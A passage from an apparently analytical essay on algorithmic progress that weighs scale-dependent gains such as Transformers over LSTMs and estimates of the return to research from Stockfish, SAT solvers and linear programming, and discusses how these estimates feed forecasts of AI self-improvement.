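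The gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers grows with computing power, much as the gain from a chess method that lowers the branching factor does. Training compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so a single invention of this kind could look like years of steady algorithmic progress. A series of ever-larger modern models appears to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but shows no improvement when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

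This weakens the case for extrapolation, since a smooth trend that depends on growing budgets should slow when those budgets stop growing. It also makes jumps hard to spot early, because an important method may look unremarkable in a small experiment, as the best modern SAT solver did on the 1999 computer.

But the 88% figure is much less certain than Hyatt's results. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters, tiny by 2023 standards, and a small error in the measured slope becomes very large when extrapolated to much larger models. They did not test training data or anything introduced after 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had considered this kind of scale-dependent gain and judged it negligible, because adding it hardly improved the fit to published results. Controlled experiments are better evidence than a fit to scattered publications, at least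 for the direction of the effect, but its size at large scale is still uncertain.

### Returns to research, measured from Stockfish

Economists use a simple model to ask whether progress gets harder as a field advances. If A is the efficiency of the software and I is research effort, then

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ.

A larger β means progress slows more as the software improves, λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time, and θ is a constant. The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research. If effort grows by 10% a year for long enough, efficiency will grow by about 10r% a year. In the simplest case, where AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of computers, doubling their efficiency also doubles the research effort. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

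*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) applies the model to Stockfish, which has unusually detailed records. The paper measures effort by the number of tests Fishtest completed each day and converts Elo gains into equivalent speedups. It estimates r at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. Simply dividing the 55% annual growth in efficiency by the 23% annual growth in effort would have given 2.4.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the result weak evidence against runaway progress, if AI research resembles chess programming. It also warns that software may advance more slowly without better hardware, an effect the simple case leaves out.

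The estimate depends heavily on its conversion from Elo, which counts every 99 points as a doubling of speed. In the older Stockfish tests described earlier, a doubling was worth about 130 points in 10-second games and 73 in one-minute games. Changing the conversion rescales r in proportion, so the same Elo gains would give an r of about 0.6 using the 10-second rate and 1.1 using the one-minute rate. The choice of thinking time alone can therefore move the estimate across the threshold.

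The number of tests is also a doubtful measure of effort. Volunteers may donate more computer time when Stockfish is improving quickly, and the study could not correct for this. Fishtest's records also leave out the work of the shogi programmers who developed NNUE, the source of Stockfish's largest gain.

NNUE also made the model harder to test. The paper fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and tested it on the rest, a split chosen so that NNUE fell in the first part. If NNUE had fallen in the second, the fitted model would have predicted almost no large jumps, and its score would have depended mostly on how poorly it predicted NNUE. Even the final model rarely produced a jump that large in simulations. This is a serious difficulty for forecasting rare jumps, because a record with no jumps gives almost no information about how large the first one will be.

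Estimates for other fields are higher but much less certain. The median is 3.5 for SAT solvers, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 6.9, and 1.1 for linear programming, with a range of 0.2 to 3.1. Each estimate uses a single average rate of progress. For linear programming, that rate is a doubling every 6.3 years from 1998 to 2018, but Bixby's figures for 1988 to 2004 imply a doubling every 1.4 years.

Forecasts of AI already use these numbers. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, takes its return of 1.25 from the same line of research, including the chess data, so its agreement with those estimates is not independent support. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes measuring the return to AI research by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort. This calculation is correct when both grow at steady rates, but it gave a figure three times too high for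 Stockfish. For AI itself, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports estimates both above and below 1 and describes the data as very imperfect.

### Which inferences hold outside chess

Some ideas in chess, Go and integer programming were not used until long after they were published, so a forecaster should expect some future gains to come from ideas already in print. The number of such ideas that fail is unknown in all three fields. Evidence from chess, shogi and language models suggests that the gains from different methods overlap, which is enough reason to distrust any forecast that adds up gains measured separately. Evidence from chess, SAT and language models also suggests that a method's value depends on computing power, and the SAT results do not rely on ratings or extrapolation.

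The largest jumps in chess, Go and integer programming each equaled roughly four years of normal progress. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the three fields measure progress in different units and these are the most famous jumps in each. There is good evidence of steady progress at the frontier in chess and some in Go, but linear programming was thought to be mature, then improved rapidly, then stalled, all within 25 years.

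The estimate of r from detailed records comes from Stockfish alone, as does most of the evidence that thousands of tiny, tested changes can keep a mature program improving. Few AI systems have a test that is as easy to run and gives as clear a result as a game of chess.
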